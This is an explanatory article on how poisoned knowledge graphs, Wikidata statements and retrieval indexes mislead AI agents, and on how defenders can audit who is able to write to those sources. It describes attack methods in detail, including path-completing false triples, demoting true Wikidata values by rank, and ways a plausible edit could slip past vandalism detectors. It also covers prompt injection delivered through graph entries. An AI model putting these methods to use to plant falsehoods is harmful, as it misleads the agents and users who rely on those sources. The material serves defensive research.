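# Poisoned knowledge graphs and retrieval indexes: how AI agents are misled and how to defend them

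## What agents look up and how a false entry misleads them

An AI agent is a language model that can use software to act, for example by searching a database, running a program or filing a ticket. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop", where LLM stands for large language model. Agents often look things up because a model's built-in knowledge stops at the date its training ended and doesn't include a company's private records. They search the web, query open databases such as the volunteer-edited Wikidata, and read internal data stores that other programs fill automatically.

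Anyone who can write to one of these sources can influence the agents that read it. Poisoning means deliberately adding or changing entries in a source so that a system reading it makes errors. The false record is called a planted entry. The attacker does not need to change the model or its instructions. The stakes are higher than with a chatbot because an agent may act on the wrong answer. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, describes systems that change things in the outside world with little or no human oversight.

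### How a lookup reaches the model

A tool is a function that the model can have other software run. The developer supplies a list of tools, giving each one's name, purpose and inputs. When the model needs a fact, it writes a request that names a tool and fills in the inputs. Ordinary software runs the request against the store and adds the result to the prompt, which is all the text the model reads before it writes more. The model never inspects the store itself and sees only a few lines of returned text, next to the user's question and the developer's instructions.

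The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for this exchange. Anthropic released it in November 2024, and McCaffrey (2026), in *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, calls it the standard way to connect agents to outside tools and data. The AI application, called the "host", contains a "client" that maintains a connection to a "server", a program that gives access to the data. The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* describes a server that offers tools for querying a database, along with a description of how the data is laid out. In July 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) maintainers counted nearly half a billion monthly downloads of their main software kits, so a weakness in how agents treat tool results would affect many systems.

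According to the Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a server can publish a schema that lists the fields in a result and the type of value each one holds, and clients should check results against it. This check catches a missing field or a word where a number belongs, but not a false fact in the right format.

### Triples, properties and paths

A knowledge graph stores facts as things and the relations between them. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Safety*, use an example small enough to draw in one line:

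Cardiff → *located in* → Wales → *contained in* → United Kingdom

Cardiff, Wales and the United Kingdom are nodes. The arrows are edges, and each edge and the nodes at its two ends form a triple, such as (Cardiff, located in, Wales). In symbols, a graph has a set of entities *E*, a set of relations *R* and a set of triples *T* ⊆ *E* × *R* × *E*. Many graph databases also attach labelled values, called properties, to a node, such as Cardiff's population.

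To find from the drawing that Cardiff is in the United Kingdom, an agent has to follow two edges in a row, called a multi-hop path, because no single triple states it. Such paths are much of the reason for keeping facts in a graph, but they also help an attacker, because one false edge can complete a path whose other edges are all true. Zhao and colleagues illustrate this with the question of which country the film *Manchester by the Sea* was shot in. Adding a single edge between Manchester and England extends the path to the United Kingdom, although the film was shot in Massachusetts.

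### Three ways to search

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches outside material and adds it to the prompt before answering a question. What an attacker has to write depends on how the system stores and fetches that material.

KG-RAG fetches from a knowledge graph that already exists. Zhao and colleagues describe two stages. A retriever first picks out the small part of the graph most relevant to the question, and the language model then answers using both the question and that part. Some retrievers score triples one at a time, while others have a model propose a chain of relations and then look for paths in the graph that fit it. An agent can also skip the retriever and write a query in a formal language, such as Cypher for the Neo4j graph database or SPARQL for Wikidata. Such a query returns whatever matches its pattern, so a planted triple only has to fit that pattern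 and doesn't have to outrank other triples.

GraphRAG builds its graph from documents. *GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes how software cuts the documents into chunks and a language model extracts entities and relations from each chunk. The system then groups closely linked entities into communities and writes a summary of each. Given reports about the Stuxnet malware, the graph might contain an edge from Stuxnet to the technique it uses, DLL injection, and another from DLL injection to a countermeasure. The system can then follow both edges to answer a question about stopping Stuxnet. An attacker on GraphRAG writes text and can't be sure that the model will extract the intended edge from it. Zhao and colleagues note that many researchers also call KG-RAG systems "GraphRAG".

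The most common design has no graph and searches text passages by similarity. A model converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The system also computes an embedding for the question and fetches the passages whose embeddings are closest to it. The searchable store of passages is called a retrieval index. In some KG-RAG systems, the index holds graph triples, which are searched in the same way. To mislead the agent, a planted passage must have an embedding close to the question's and contain the false answer.

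Real agents mix these designs. Anthropic describes teams that still use embedding search to fetch some passages before the model starts, then let the agent run its own queries as it works.

### A coding agent and a function that does not exist

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent whether a web application is safe from SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into an input field and the database executes them. The usual protection is to clean the input between the function that receives it and the function that queries the database. Large companies keep graphs of their own code, in which the nodes are functions and the edges are calls between them, and the agent can look up the answer in such a graph.

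Kereopa-Yorke, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Oracle Poisoning*, staged this case on a working code graph of about 42 million nodes. Before the attack, the agent searched for the function that handles user requests, found nothing, and answered: "I cannot confirm that input sanitisation exists on this path." The researchers then created three nodes and joined them into a chain:

request handler → *calls* → input sanitiser → *calls* → database executor

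The sanitiser, the function that supposedly cleans the input, does not exist in the company's code. When asked again, the agent followed the chain and concluded that the risk "appears to be mitigated".

The agent reasoned, roughly, that input is safe if it passes through a sanitiser before it reaches the database. The graph has an edge from the handler to a sanitiser and another from the sanitiser to the database function, so the agent concluded that the input was sanitised and the risk was under control. The reasoning is valid, and a human reviewer with the same query result might well write the same thing. The error is in the unstated premise that the graph matches the code. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues formalise this by writing the agent's conclusion as *A*(*T*(*G*)), where *G* is the graph, *T* the tool and *A* the agent. The attack succeeds if a changed graph *G′* gives a different conclusion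 while the agent's reasoning over *G′* stays internally consistent.

The researchers' phrase "correct reasoning" is a little generous. A node named as a sanitiser is weak evidence that the function cleans anything properly, and one safe path does not rule out an unsafe one, so a demanding reviewer would open the source file. But nothing in the query result was inconsistent, so the agent needed to check a second source, not reason more carefully about the same result, to expose the fake.

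### Other attacks that end in the same wrong answer

An attacker could make the coding agent give the same false "yes" in other ways, and a defence against one may not work against another.

In prompt injection, the attacker hides a command in something the agent will read, such as a code comment ordering it to report that all inputs are clean. A filter that scans incoming text for commands could detect that comment, but it would find no commands in the three planted nodes, which contain only statements about which function calls which. The two attacks can overlap, because a node's properties can hold any text, including a command. A graph entry that contains a command is prompt injection delivered through the graph.

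Training-data poisoning damages the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so every copy of the model has the damage and cleaning the database does not remove it. A planted entry misleads only the systems that read it, and deleting it corrects the next lookup unless an agent has already saved its wrong conclusion somewhere else. Official lists of threats do not always distinguish the two. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues point out that MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on machine learning, has an entry for poisoned training data but none for false data in a store that a model reads while in use.

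Tool poisoning changes a tool's description. The model reads these descriptions to decide what to call and how, so a doctored one works much like an instruction. Under the Model Context Protocol, developers should distrust descriptions of a tool's behaviour unless they come from a trusted server. That advice does not address the sanitiser case, because the server was legitimate and the tool returned the contents of the graph, as described.

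### Why a triple looks like a fact

A planning document might say, "We intend to route requests through the new sanitiser once the security team signs off." Reduced to a triple, this becomes (request handler, calls, input sanitiser), which omits the author, the date, the intention and the condition. Some databases can store such details alongside an entry, but a plain query does not return them, so a triple entered by a careful engineer looks the same as one added by a stranger last night.

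The evidence is mixed on whether models believe structured data because it is structured. In *Format as a Prior*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave ten mostly small models pairs of contradictory claims in different formats. The models favoured both triples and ordinary prose over tables and infoboxes. More worryingly for a defender, they mentioned the contradiction in only 3% to 24% of answers and leaned towards whichever side had more entries. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues varied the packaging of the sanitiser data for one model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model accepted the data in all 40 trials when it arrived as a tool result in JSON, a format of labelled fields, and in 30 of 40 when the tool result was plain text. But it also accepted the data every time it came in a user's message, in either format.

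*Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?* (Bronder, 2026) tested the effect of the channel more directly. Claude Opus 5 had to give the colour code of an invented item, or abstain, after a wrong code had appeared somewhere in the conversation. It adopted the wrong code in 14 of 24 trials when a tool result contained it, and in none of 22 when an earlier remark by the assistant did. In a repeat four days later, the counts were 7 of 24 and 0 of 24. But when the user's message announced both a tool result and a plain-text record in advance, the plain text misled the model in 60 of 60 trials and the tool result in 57 of 60. Presenting the code as the relevant record seems to have mattered at least as much as putting it in a tool result. Restoring some of the missing context did not help much either. A tool result with ten extra fields of metadata, one of which marked it as unchecked,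 still misled the model in 15 of 24 trials. These results come from one model on one artificial task, so the exact rates should not be assumed to hold for other systems.

Models do overrule their tools in some settings. *When to Trust Tools?* (2026) found that in mathematics problems, 40% to 60% of wrong answers involved a conflict between the model's reasoning and a tool's output, and the model followed its own reasoning in more than half of the conflicts. This is probably because a model can work out a mathematics problem itself. When it queries whether a particular function exists in a company's private code, it has no answer of its own to compare with the result.

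### Three measures

Studies of these attacks report several rates. Attack success rate is the share of targeted questions on which the attack produces the result that the study counts as a success. Clean accuracy is the share of questions that the system answers correctly without any poisoning. Refusal rate is the share of questions that it declines to answer.

Attack success rate needs the most care because Liang and colleagues define it in two ways. A targeted attack succeeds only if the system gives the attacker's chosen answer, such as "yes, the input is cleaned". An untargeted attack succeeds if the system gives any answer that differs from the correct one. A system that gets 30 of 100 questions wrong on an untouched graph would therefore start with an untargeted "success" rate of 30%, and the formula, read literally, also counts a refusal as a success. The figure means little without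 the clean accuracy beside it. Refusals also matter when judging defences, since a system that declines every question is never misled but is useless. In Bronder's experiment, the model abstained in 18 of 36 trials with the metadata wrapper and in 11 of 36 with the bare tool result. In the 12 trials where the record was true, it answered correctly 3 times with the wrapper and 11 times without it. The wrapper also added two caution notices and reordered the record, so the difference cannot be attributed to the "unchecked" mark alone.

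## Finding out who can write to a source

The fake sanitiser misled the coding agent only because the researchers could create nodes in the company's code graph. The first step in defending an agent is therefore to list every write path into each source it reads. A write path is any way to add or change the source's content. For each path, the defender notes who controls it and how soon a change reaches the agent.

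People with accounts are easy to list, but programs also write to sources, such as a nightly job that copies records from another system, a web crawler, a build process that regenerates a graph from source code, or the agent itself if its login permits writing. Each program has its own inputs, so the defender has to trace them back to someone trustworthy. Programs can cause trouble by passing on changes either too quickly or too slowly. If changes arrive within seconds, nobody has time to catch a false entry before an agent reads it. If they arrive once a month, the agent may keep reading a false entry for weeks after someone has corrected the original.

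### Five conditions to check

Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues list five preconditions for their attack and regard any system that meets all of them as potentially vulnerable. A defender can put them as questions about a source:

1. Do agents query a structured store of data?
2. Can an attacker write to it? The researchers tie this to a common cause, which is that the agent's tools connect to the database with a shared login and nothing limits what each user may do.
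3. Do individual entries lack provenance, the record of who or what wrote them, when, and from which document?
4. Does the agent treat query results as true?
5. Does nobody check the entries against the authoritative source, such as the code that a code graph describes?

The code graph they attacked met all five. Its tools reached the database through one shared session without per-user roles, so anyone who could log in to the tools could also create, alter and delete nodes. An outsider could do the same by persuading an employee to run a prepared query or by compromising the pipeline that feeds the graph. On cloud-hosted systems, a program on an employee's machine may also inherit a saved access token, which would give an outsider who controls that program the employee's access.

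The graph had weaker protection than the code it describes. An engineer needs write access to the repository to change the code, a colleague reviews the change, and the version history records who made it. None of these controls applied to changes to the graph. When the team rechecked the deployment after the experiments, all five conditions still held.

Wikidata makes a useful contrast because its openness is deliberate and its record-keeping is much better.

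| Condition | Private code graph | Wikidata |
|---|---|---|
| Agents query a structured store | Yes | Yes, partly through tools made for AI systems |
| An attacker can write to it | Yes, through a shared login | Yes, because anyone can edit |
| Entries lack provenance | Yes | No, but a query may leave the provenance out |
| The agent treats results as true | Yes, in the published tests | Depends on the agent |
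| Nobody checks entries against an authority | Yes | Partly: volunteers review edits after publication |

The third condition is better applied to what reaches the agent than to what the database stores. On a strict reading, Wikidata passes because it does not meet that condition, but this would be the wrong conclusion for an agent that receives bare triples.

### What a Wikidata statement contains

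Volunteers have edited Wikidata since 2012. Wikimedia Enterprise, which supplies Wikimedia data to large reusers, counts over 120 million entities in it, and Heise's *Wikidata, world's largest structured knowledge DB, offers MCP access* reports around 24,000 volunteers. *Graph-Linguistic Fusion* (Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues, 2025) notes that search engines and the voice assistants Siri and Alexa use Wikidata.

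Each thing in Wikidata has a page called an item, with a name (the "label"), a short description, alternative names and links to the matching Wikipedia articles. The facts on the page are called statements. A statement pairs a property, which is Wikidata's word for a relation, with a value. Sarabadani, Halfaker and Taraborelli (2017), in *Building Automated Vandalism Detection Tools for Wikidata*, give the example of the San Francisco item, where the property "sister city" has the value Paris. So far this is an ordinary triple, but editors can attach more to it:

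- A qualifier narrows the claim, for instance by giving the date of the census behind a population figure.
- A reference points to a source that supports the claim.
- A rank marks how the value stands against other values for the same property.

Wikidata's statement ranks deserve more attention from defenders than they get. According to a task on Wikimedia Phabricator, the public tracker for work on Wikimedia software, "normal" is the default rank, "preferred" marks the most current value or the one that best represents consensus, and "deprecated" marks a known error. The "best" values are the preferred ones or, if there are none, the normal ones. A "truthy" result contains only the best values, without their qualifiers and references. According to Wikidata's help pages, data users do not see deprecated statements unless they ask for them.

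Someone can therefore change what an agent reads without deleting anything. If they give a false value preferred rank, a true value with normal rank drops out of truthy results. They can also give a true value deprecated rank, which removes it from most queries but leaves it visible on the page.

References are only a limited check on Wikidata's claims. Wikidata's rules call for reliable sources, but only "many" of its claims have references, according to *Vector Database*, the documentation for Wikidata's AI search index. A reference shows only that an editor cited something, so someone still has to open the source to check whether it supports the value. Wikidata's help pages also let editors record contradictory values from different sources. They leave disputes to community consensus, which a preferred rank should then indicate.

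### Who can add, change and delete

Anyone can edit an ordinary Wikidata item, with or without an account. Since 12 November 2025, Wikidata has given logged-out editors a temporary account. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Follow-up investigation of temporary accounts deployment on large wikis* compared the 30 days before the change with the 30 days after and found no significant difference in the share of edits from logged-out editors.

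In most of Wikidata, editing or deleting triples requires no more permission than adding them. Zhao and colleagues nevertheless allowed their simulated attacker only to add triples, giving as one reason that many knowledge graphs, "e.g., Wikidata", require additional permissions for editing or deletion. Heindorf, Potthast and colleagues (2015), in *Towards Vandalism Detection in Knowledge Bases*, note that anyone, including unregistered users, can undo an edit or restore an older version. In a collection of human edits from 2021 to 2023, Trokhymovych and colleagues counted about 1.1 million that changed existing content and 530,000 that removed some. Anonymous editors made 24% of the changes and 14% of the removals.

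The claim is right in two narrower cases. Only administrators can delete a whole Wikidata item, and new and logged-out editors cannot change semi-protected items. But an attacker can usually remove or demote the true statement as well as add a false one, so experiments that allow only additions are more likely to understate the danger than exaggerate it.

The community agreed to apply semi-protection to items that appear on 500 or more Wikimedia pages. A count on Wikimedia Phabricator found about 48,000 items with indefinite semi-protection, or roughly one in 2,500 of Wikidata's 120 million entities. Before the rule took effect in 2019, administrators were reportedly unwilling to protect even the most common items for long, because many contributors to other Wikimedia projects are new to Wikidata and protection would have stopped them from adding their new articles. The threshold is also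 a poor guide for an agent's owner, because an item about a small supplier or a minor chemical may appear on only three Wikipedia pages and still determine what a purchasing agent does.

Bots also write to Wikidata. Heindorf and colleagues found that community-approved bots had made 85% of all revisions up to November 2014. Approval does not guarantee that the facts a bot imports are true. When a bot imports from an outside database, anyone who can write to that database can in effect write to Wikidata.

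Volunteers called patrollers review changes after they go live, while the music database MusicBrainz holds certain kinds of edits for a seven-day review, as one commenter on Phabricator noted when asking for better protection. Patrollers use lists of items they follow and automatic reports of statements that break simple rules, such as a cat recorded as the spouse of a human. In 2015, about 200 administrators and other privileged users could undo all of an editor's latest consecutive changes to an item with a one-click command called rollback.

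As a check on their data, Heindorf and colleagues looked at 1,000 inconspicuous edits and judged 11 to be vandalism. At that rate, the roughly 24 million manual edits made by then would include about 260,000 undetected cases. The sample contained only 11 cases, so the true figure could easily be half that or nearly double, and editors may have repaired some of the damage by hand. Even the low end is above the 103,205 edits that privileged users had rolled back.

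### How soon an edit reaches an agent

An agent can read Wikidata in several ways, and how soon it sees an edit depends on which one it uses. The SPARQL query service works on live data. MediaWiki's *User Manual* also describes a weekly dump of the whole data set, which a company can load into its own database. Wikimedia Enterprise sells snapshots, single items on demand, and a feed of changes, either continuous or in hourly batches. If a company uses the weekly dump, patrollers have up to a week to catch a false statement before it is copied, but a false statement that is copied stays in the company's database until the next load.

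In October 2025 Wikidata's developers released a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. Wikidata's *MCP* describes two tools for reading statements. The basic one lists an item's statements as triples and leaves out qualifiers, deprecated values and references. The other returns all of these, but only for one item and one property at a time. The documentation recommends the basic tool for a fast overview and the fuller one when provenance matters. An agent that uses only the basic tool never sees the references.

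The vector database, an embedding index of Wikidata for AI systems, covers the roughly 30 million items that have at least one Wikipedia article. Its embeddings still come from the September 2024 dump, so an edit made today cannot change an item's embedding. This protects only the search step, because the index returns item identifiers and similarity scores, and the documentation describes applications that then fetch the most recent data from Wikidata. An agent that works this way may read a statement that someone planted a minute ago.

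### False statements that reached other products

In 2017, iPhone users who asked for Bulgaria's national anthem got the pop song "Despacito" as the answer. Trokhymovych and colleagues trace this to a vandalised statement in Wikidata's item for Bulgaria.

A false death date caused more alarm in July 2018, when a user added one to the item for the comic-book writer Stan Lee and Siri told people that he had died on 2 July. A father and son heard this when they asked how old Lee was. Gizmodo's *Siri Erroneously Told People Stan Lee Was Dead* (2018) reported that the date seems to have lasted less than a day and that the user lost their account, apparently not for the first time.

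Before the 2019 protection rule, someone also changed the Russian label for Russia on Wikidata to "mainkra". That one edit altered thousands of articles on Russian Wikipedia, which took the country's name from Wikidata. Editors reverted it in less than an hour, but according to Wikimedia Phabricator, many readers still saw the word because the articles were slow to update. This is the most instructive of the three cases for a defender because it shows that readers can still see an error after the source has been corrected. An agent's owner therefore has to measure how long a correction takes to reach readers.

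All three falsehoods were easy to spot for anyone who knew the anthem, checked the news or read the word "mainkra", so their correction within hours is a poor guide to how long a subtle one would last. Trokhymovych and colleagues found that vandalism in non-English text stays on Wikidata more than twice as long as vandalism in English.

### What vandalism detectors catch

Wikidata receives about 10 edits a second, far more than patrollers can read, so software scores each edit by how likely it is to be vandalism. Patrollers review the highest-scoring edits first.

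Sarabadani and colleagues built the first such system to see regular use, which ran on ORES, a Wikimedia service. They took 500,000 human edits from 2015 and labelled an edit as vandalism if someone had reverted it and its author was not a trusted user, leaving out merges and edits that came from other wikis. They trained a random forest, a model that combines the votes of many decision trees, on 400,000 edits and tested it on the rest. Patrollers who reviewed only the 1.8% of edits that the model rated most likely to be vandalism would have caught 89% of the vandalism.

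Most of that success came from knowing who made the edit. The model used account age, administrator status and whether the editor was anonymous, along with counts of what had changed. Without the information about the editor, its precision (the share of flagged edits that were vandalism) was close to zero at almost any setting. The result is also partly circular, as the researchers acknowledge, because the labels depended on whether the editor was trusted. In a second check, on 10,000 new edits, they found 17 cases of vandalism, all among the 100 edits with the highest scores. But they read only those 100, the reverted edits, and samples from each band of scores, so they would have missed most low-scoring vandalism that nobody had reverted.

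The 2025 system, Graph2Text, reads the content of an edit much more closely. It works in three steps:

1. Software compares the item before and after the edit and lists each change. It turns changed triples into text by replacing their identifiers with English labels, and marks each change as an insertion, a removal or an alteration.
2. A multilingual language model, small enough to run without graphics processors, scores each change separately. The system averages the scores.
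3. A second model combines that average with facts about the edit and the editor, such as the age of the account, and estimates the probability that someone will revert the edit.

Trokhymovych and colleagues collected about 4.8 million human edits made between September 2021 and September 2023 and kept the last three months for testing. They again treated reverts as the sign of vandalism. They excluded edits that people had reverted themselves and "edit wars", in which editors repeatedly undo each other. Together these made up 57.7% of the reverted edits.

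The main measure is AUC, the probability that the system gives a randomly chosen bad edit a higher score than a randomly chosen good one. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect system 1. Graph2Text scored 0.924. Patrollers using it would have to review 29% of edits to catch 99% of the vandalism, compared with 55% using ORES. They would have to review only 9% to catch 90% of the vandalism, so raising the catch rate from 90% to 99% more than triples the number of edits to review.

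An experienced editor also judged 1,000 test edits without relying on the revert labels, and was sure about 755 of them. Graph2Text scored 0.932 on those 755. The 2017 paper reported 0.941 for the older system, but on different edits with different labels. On the newer test edits, Graph2Text clearly beat ORES.

A version of the 2025 system that ignored the editor did about as well as one that used only information about the editor and the circumstances of the edit, which is an advance on 2017. The full system still flagged anonymous users 4.4 times as often as registered ones, compared with 5.7 times for ORES. The researchers wanted further testing and a discussion with Wikidata's editors before anyone deployed it.

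### Why a plausible falsehood may get through

Neither detector was designed for a case where someone with a two-year-old account changes a small company's founding year from 1987 to 1978 and cites a real book that few people own.

The main problem is the training labels. Both systems learned from reverts, so they learned to recognise what patrollers had already noticed. A falsehood that nobody caught is labelled as a good edit in the training data. The more convincing a planted statement is, the more likely it is that the model was trained to approve similar ones.

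The content model also has little information to use. "Founded in: 1978" is an ordinary sentence, and no step in the system checks the book or compares the date with another database. Researchers have started to use language models to check whether statements are true, but that is a separate task. Graph2Text also does not process changes to qualifiers or ranks, which its developers list as a limitation. If an edit only changes a true statement's rank to deprecated, the content model has no changed triple to read, so the system must rely on information about the editor.

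An attacker can improve that part of the score by waiting. In the 2015 data, anonymous users committed 86% of the vandalism, mostly in text and in links to Wikipedia. Vandals with accounts more often targeted statements, which are what agents read. Heindorf and colleagues found that about 40% of all vandalism was in structured content, where it followed every formatting rule but was factually wrong. Because the code and data for Graph2Text are public, a careful attacker could test an edit before making it. The researchers acknowledge this risk and accept it in exchange for outside scrutiny.

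The detectors are still useful for defending an agent, because they remove crude damage quickly and an agent would probably repeat such damage as readily as Siri did. But the AUC of 0.924 was measured on past vandalism, so it doesn't show how likely a detector is to catch a deliberate, well-referenced lie. Neither team tested for that.

### Private graphs, crawled documents and agent memory

Most companies' agents also read sources that no volunteer patrols. The inventory for these looks quite different.

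| Source | Who can change what the agent reads | How soon a change arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Wikidata, live queries | Anyone, except on protected items | Almost at once |
| Wikidata, weekly dump | The same people | At the next download |
| Private graph with a shared login | Anyone who can use the login, and anyone who controls a feed into the graph | At the next query, or after the next import |
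| Crawled document store | Anyone who can publish on a crawled page | After the next crawl and indexing |
| The agent's own memory graph | The agent, and so anyone whose text it reads | At the next recall |

To find out who can write to a private graph, the defender should first check what the agent's own login can do and who else shares it, rather than start from the employee list. Making that login read-only prevents changes through it, but imports, administrators and the suppliers of upstream data can still change the graph. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues see the same weakness in Sourcegraph, a commercial code-search product with an AI assistant called Cody. They judge from its public documentation, without having attacked the product, that an attacker with access to a company's build pipeline could upload an index with false definitions, which Cody would then retrieve as authoritative.

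An attacker can write to a crawled document store without logging in to it. The defender chooses which sites to crawl and how often, but the sites' owners, and often their commenters, decide what the pages contain. An inventory of writers should therefore list each crawled domain and who can post there, not just "the web crawler." It should also include any internal wikis and shared folders that are crawled, because every employee who can edit them can write to the agent's index.

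The hardest case is a graph that the agent writes for itself, to remember facts between sessions. Although only the agent writes to it directly, it draws on web pages, emails, query results and conversations, so anyone who can change those sources can also affect the graph. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues describe a small version of this problem in the assistant for Semgrep, a tool that scans code for security flaws. The assistant keeps "memories" about a project, and a false memory that a certain check raises needless alarms could lead it to dismiss real flaws. Correcting the original source does not automatically correct the memory. If an agent had looked up Stan Lee in July 2018, while Wikidata listed a false death date for him, and stored the answer, the false date would have stayed in its memory after Wikidata was corrected.

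## How edits to a knowledge graph change an agent's conclusions

Research on poisoned knowledge graphs predates the agents that now read them, and early attacks targeted graph embeddings. An embedding model learns a list of numbers for each entity and relation from the graph's triples, then uses those numbers to predict missing facts. An attacker adds triples that shift the numbers until the model predicts something false. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues credit the founding results to a 2019 paper by Hengtong Zhang and others. More recently, *LLMAtKGE* (2025) uses language models to plan and explain such attacks.

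*On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning* (Xi, Du and colleagues, 2023) presented a more practical attack, called ROAR. One of its targets was a system that answers security analysts' questions from a threat-intelligence graph of about a million facts. The attacker trained a stand-in system on a copy of roughly 70% of the graph, calculated how the embeddings must move to favour a chosen answer, and searched for plausible facts that would move them that way. For questions about fixing flaws in Google Chrome, the attacker's answer appeared among the system's top five in 59% of cases, up from 4%. Answers to other questions hardly changed.

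Much of the work in ROAR is predicting how an edit will change the embeddings. An attacker can skip that work if the agent queries the graph directly.

### Completing a path to a wrong answer

In July 2025 Zhao and colleagues published what they describe as the first systematic study of poisoning in KG-RAG. Their attacker can read the graph, add triples to it and choose which question to target, but does not know the right answer and cannot see the system's retriever, model, prompts or replies. Every planted triple must use entities and relations already in the graph, so a check for unfamiliar names would not find it.

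The attack has three steps:

1. Choose wrong answers. GPT-4 suggests incorrect but plausible answers, and software matches them to entities in the graph until it has five. The type has to fit. A question about a country needs a wrong country, because a model would probably reject a person's name even if the graph offered one.
2. Predict the relation path. A language model trained on the graph proposes chains of relations that a system is likely to follow from the question to an answer.
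3. Complete the path. Starting from the entity named in the question, software follows every relation in the chain except the last, using triples that are already there. It then adds one triple that joins the entity it has reached to a wrong answer.

The path predictor works one relation at a time. For a question *q* and a chain *w* = (*r*₁, …, *r*ₗ), it computes

*P*(*w* | *q*) = *P*(*r*₁ | *q*) × *P*(*r*₂ | *r*₁, *q*) × … × *P*(*r*ₗ | *r*₁, …, *r*ₗ₋₁, *q*)

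Its training raises this probability for the shortest chains that connect the entity in a question to a known correct answer. If existing triples lead from the question's entity to some entity *e* along every relation in the chain except the last, *r*ₗ, the planted triple is (*e*, *r*ₗ, wrong answer). If the graph has too few such routes, or none, the software picks a random entity as a bridge and adds the edges on both sides of it.

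Zhao and colleagues allowed four planted triples for each wrong answer, or at most 20 per question. They poisoned a separate subgraph for each question. These subgraphs averaged about 4,200 triples, so the false ones made up less than half a percent of an average-sized subgraph.

### The Michelle Bachelet question

One of the test questions asks which language people speak in the place that appointed Michelle Bachelet to a governmental position. Bachelet is a former president of Chile. Before the attack, a KG-RAG system called RoG retrieved this path and answered "Spanish":

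Michelle Bachelet → *nationality* → Chile → *language spoken* → Spanish

The attack's five wrong answers were Portuguese, Italian, French, German and Dutch. Afterwards RoG retrieved seven paths, one of which still led to Spanish. Two of the others were:

Michelle Bachelet → *nationality* → Chile → *official language* → Dutch

Michelle Bachelet → *nationality* → Germany → *languages spoken* → German

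RoG now answered Italian, German, French and Spanish, in that order.

The path to Dutch starts with a true edge and ends with a false one. In the path through Germany, the false edge comes first and the triple that contains the answer, Germany's language, is true, so someone who checked only that triple would find nothing wrong.

The choice of question also helps the attacker. A country can have several languages, so adding Italian as a language of Chile contradicts nothing in the graph and breaks no formatting rule. The correct answer in the test set lists five languages (Spanish, Aymara, Mapudungun, Rapa Nui and Puquina), so RoG's reply was incomplete even before the graph was edited.

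RoG left out Dutch and Portuguese, although it had retrieved them through the same relation as French. Zhao and colleagues suspect that the model implicitly favors some of the items it receives over others, but leave the question to later work.

### What 20 false triples did to four systems

Zhao and colleagues attacked four systems that answer questions from Freebase, a large knowledge graph which researchers now use in a fixed 2015 snapshot. RoG uses a language model trained on the graph to propose relation paths and write the answer. In GCR, a graph-trained model proposes paths and candidate answers, then a general-purpose model chooses the final answer. SubgraphRAG scores triples one at a time and passes the highest-scoring ones to a general-purpose model. G-retriever collects entities and relations similar to the question and joins them into a connected subgraph.

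The table gives results for WebQSP, a set of 1,628 fairly simple questions. F1 combines precision, the share of a system's answers that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct answers that it gives. For comparison, the researchers also added 20 false triples, made by putting random entities into real triples.

| System | F1, clean graph | F1, random false triples | F1, planted triples | Attacker's answer ranked first |
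|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoG | 70.3 | 67.4 | 38.1 | 42.8% |
| SubgraphRAG | 66.9 | 66.1 | 50.2 | 18.9% |
| GCR | 71.1 | 70.1 | 63.9 | 14.4% |
| G-retriever | 52.4 | 52.2 | 46.3 | 15.0% |

The random triples did little harm, so the damage depends on where a false triple sits in the graph. Newer models show a similar pattern. In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) gave models 50 Wikidata triples per question, including the ones that lead to the answer. Replacing all the others with unrelated facts changed F1 by only 0.3 points. Testing an agent by adding random errors to its graph will therefore probably make it look much safer than it is.

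RoG's fall from 70.3 to 38.1 comes mostly from extra wrong answers. Its precision dropped from 74.0% to 34.2%, but its recall only from 76.1% to 63.9%. It still gave at least one correct answer to 75.6% of the questions, down from 85.9%. The researchers formally define the attacker's goal as a reply with no correct answer in it, and by that standard the attack usually failed. But the attack does more harm to a system that acts on its first answer, because the share of questions with a correct answer in first place fell from 79.6% to 48.5%. The share with exactly the right set of answers fell from 45.8% to 8.9% for RoG and from 51.3% to 27.5% for SubgraphRAG. SubgraphRAG's relative drop is therefore 46%, although one passage of the paper puts it at 65%.

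The effect was smaller on CWQ, a set of 3,531 harder questions. RoG's F1 fell from 54.9 to 36.5, and GCR's from 52.3 to 46.9. Both systems already got more of these questions wrong before the edits, so their scores had less room to fall.

The attack hurt RoG much more than GCR. It used RoG's own model to predict relation paths, so the planted triples lay along the routes that RoG was about to search. This is a likelier explanation for the gap, at least in part, than the one Zhao and colleagues suggest, which is that GCR benefits from having a general-purpose model make the final choice. When they replaced RoG's answer-writing model with GPT-3.5, the general-purpose model used in GCR, RoG still lost 36% of its F1, while GCR lost 10%. They argue that using RoG's model is compatible with an attacker who cannot see inside the system, because the attacker never interacts with the deployed system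 or observes its internal behaviour. That is fair, but RoG's result then shows what happens when the attacker guesses the retriever correctly.

These models are old. RoG uses a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, and GCR and SubgraphRAG ran on GPT-3.5. In one test, the most recent model in the study, a March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, took over RoG's answer-writing step, and poisoning lowered the score from 57.7 to 33.0. With GPT-4, the score fell from 61.3 to 37.3. A better model raised the clean score much more than the poisoned one, as one would expect if most of the damage happens before the answer-writing step.

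### Retrieved often, adopted less often

Zhao and colleagues measured separately how often RoG and SubgraphRAG retrieved planted triples and how often they used them. At least one planted triple reached the model in over 90% of the attacked questions, but the models used them much less often. On CWQ, SubgraphRAG included a planted answer in only about half of the cases where it had retrieved one. When a reply included a planted answer, that answer usually made up a large part of it. The effect of adding more triples levelled off at about four for each wrong answer.

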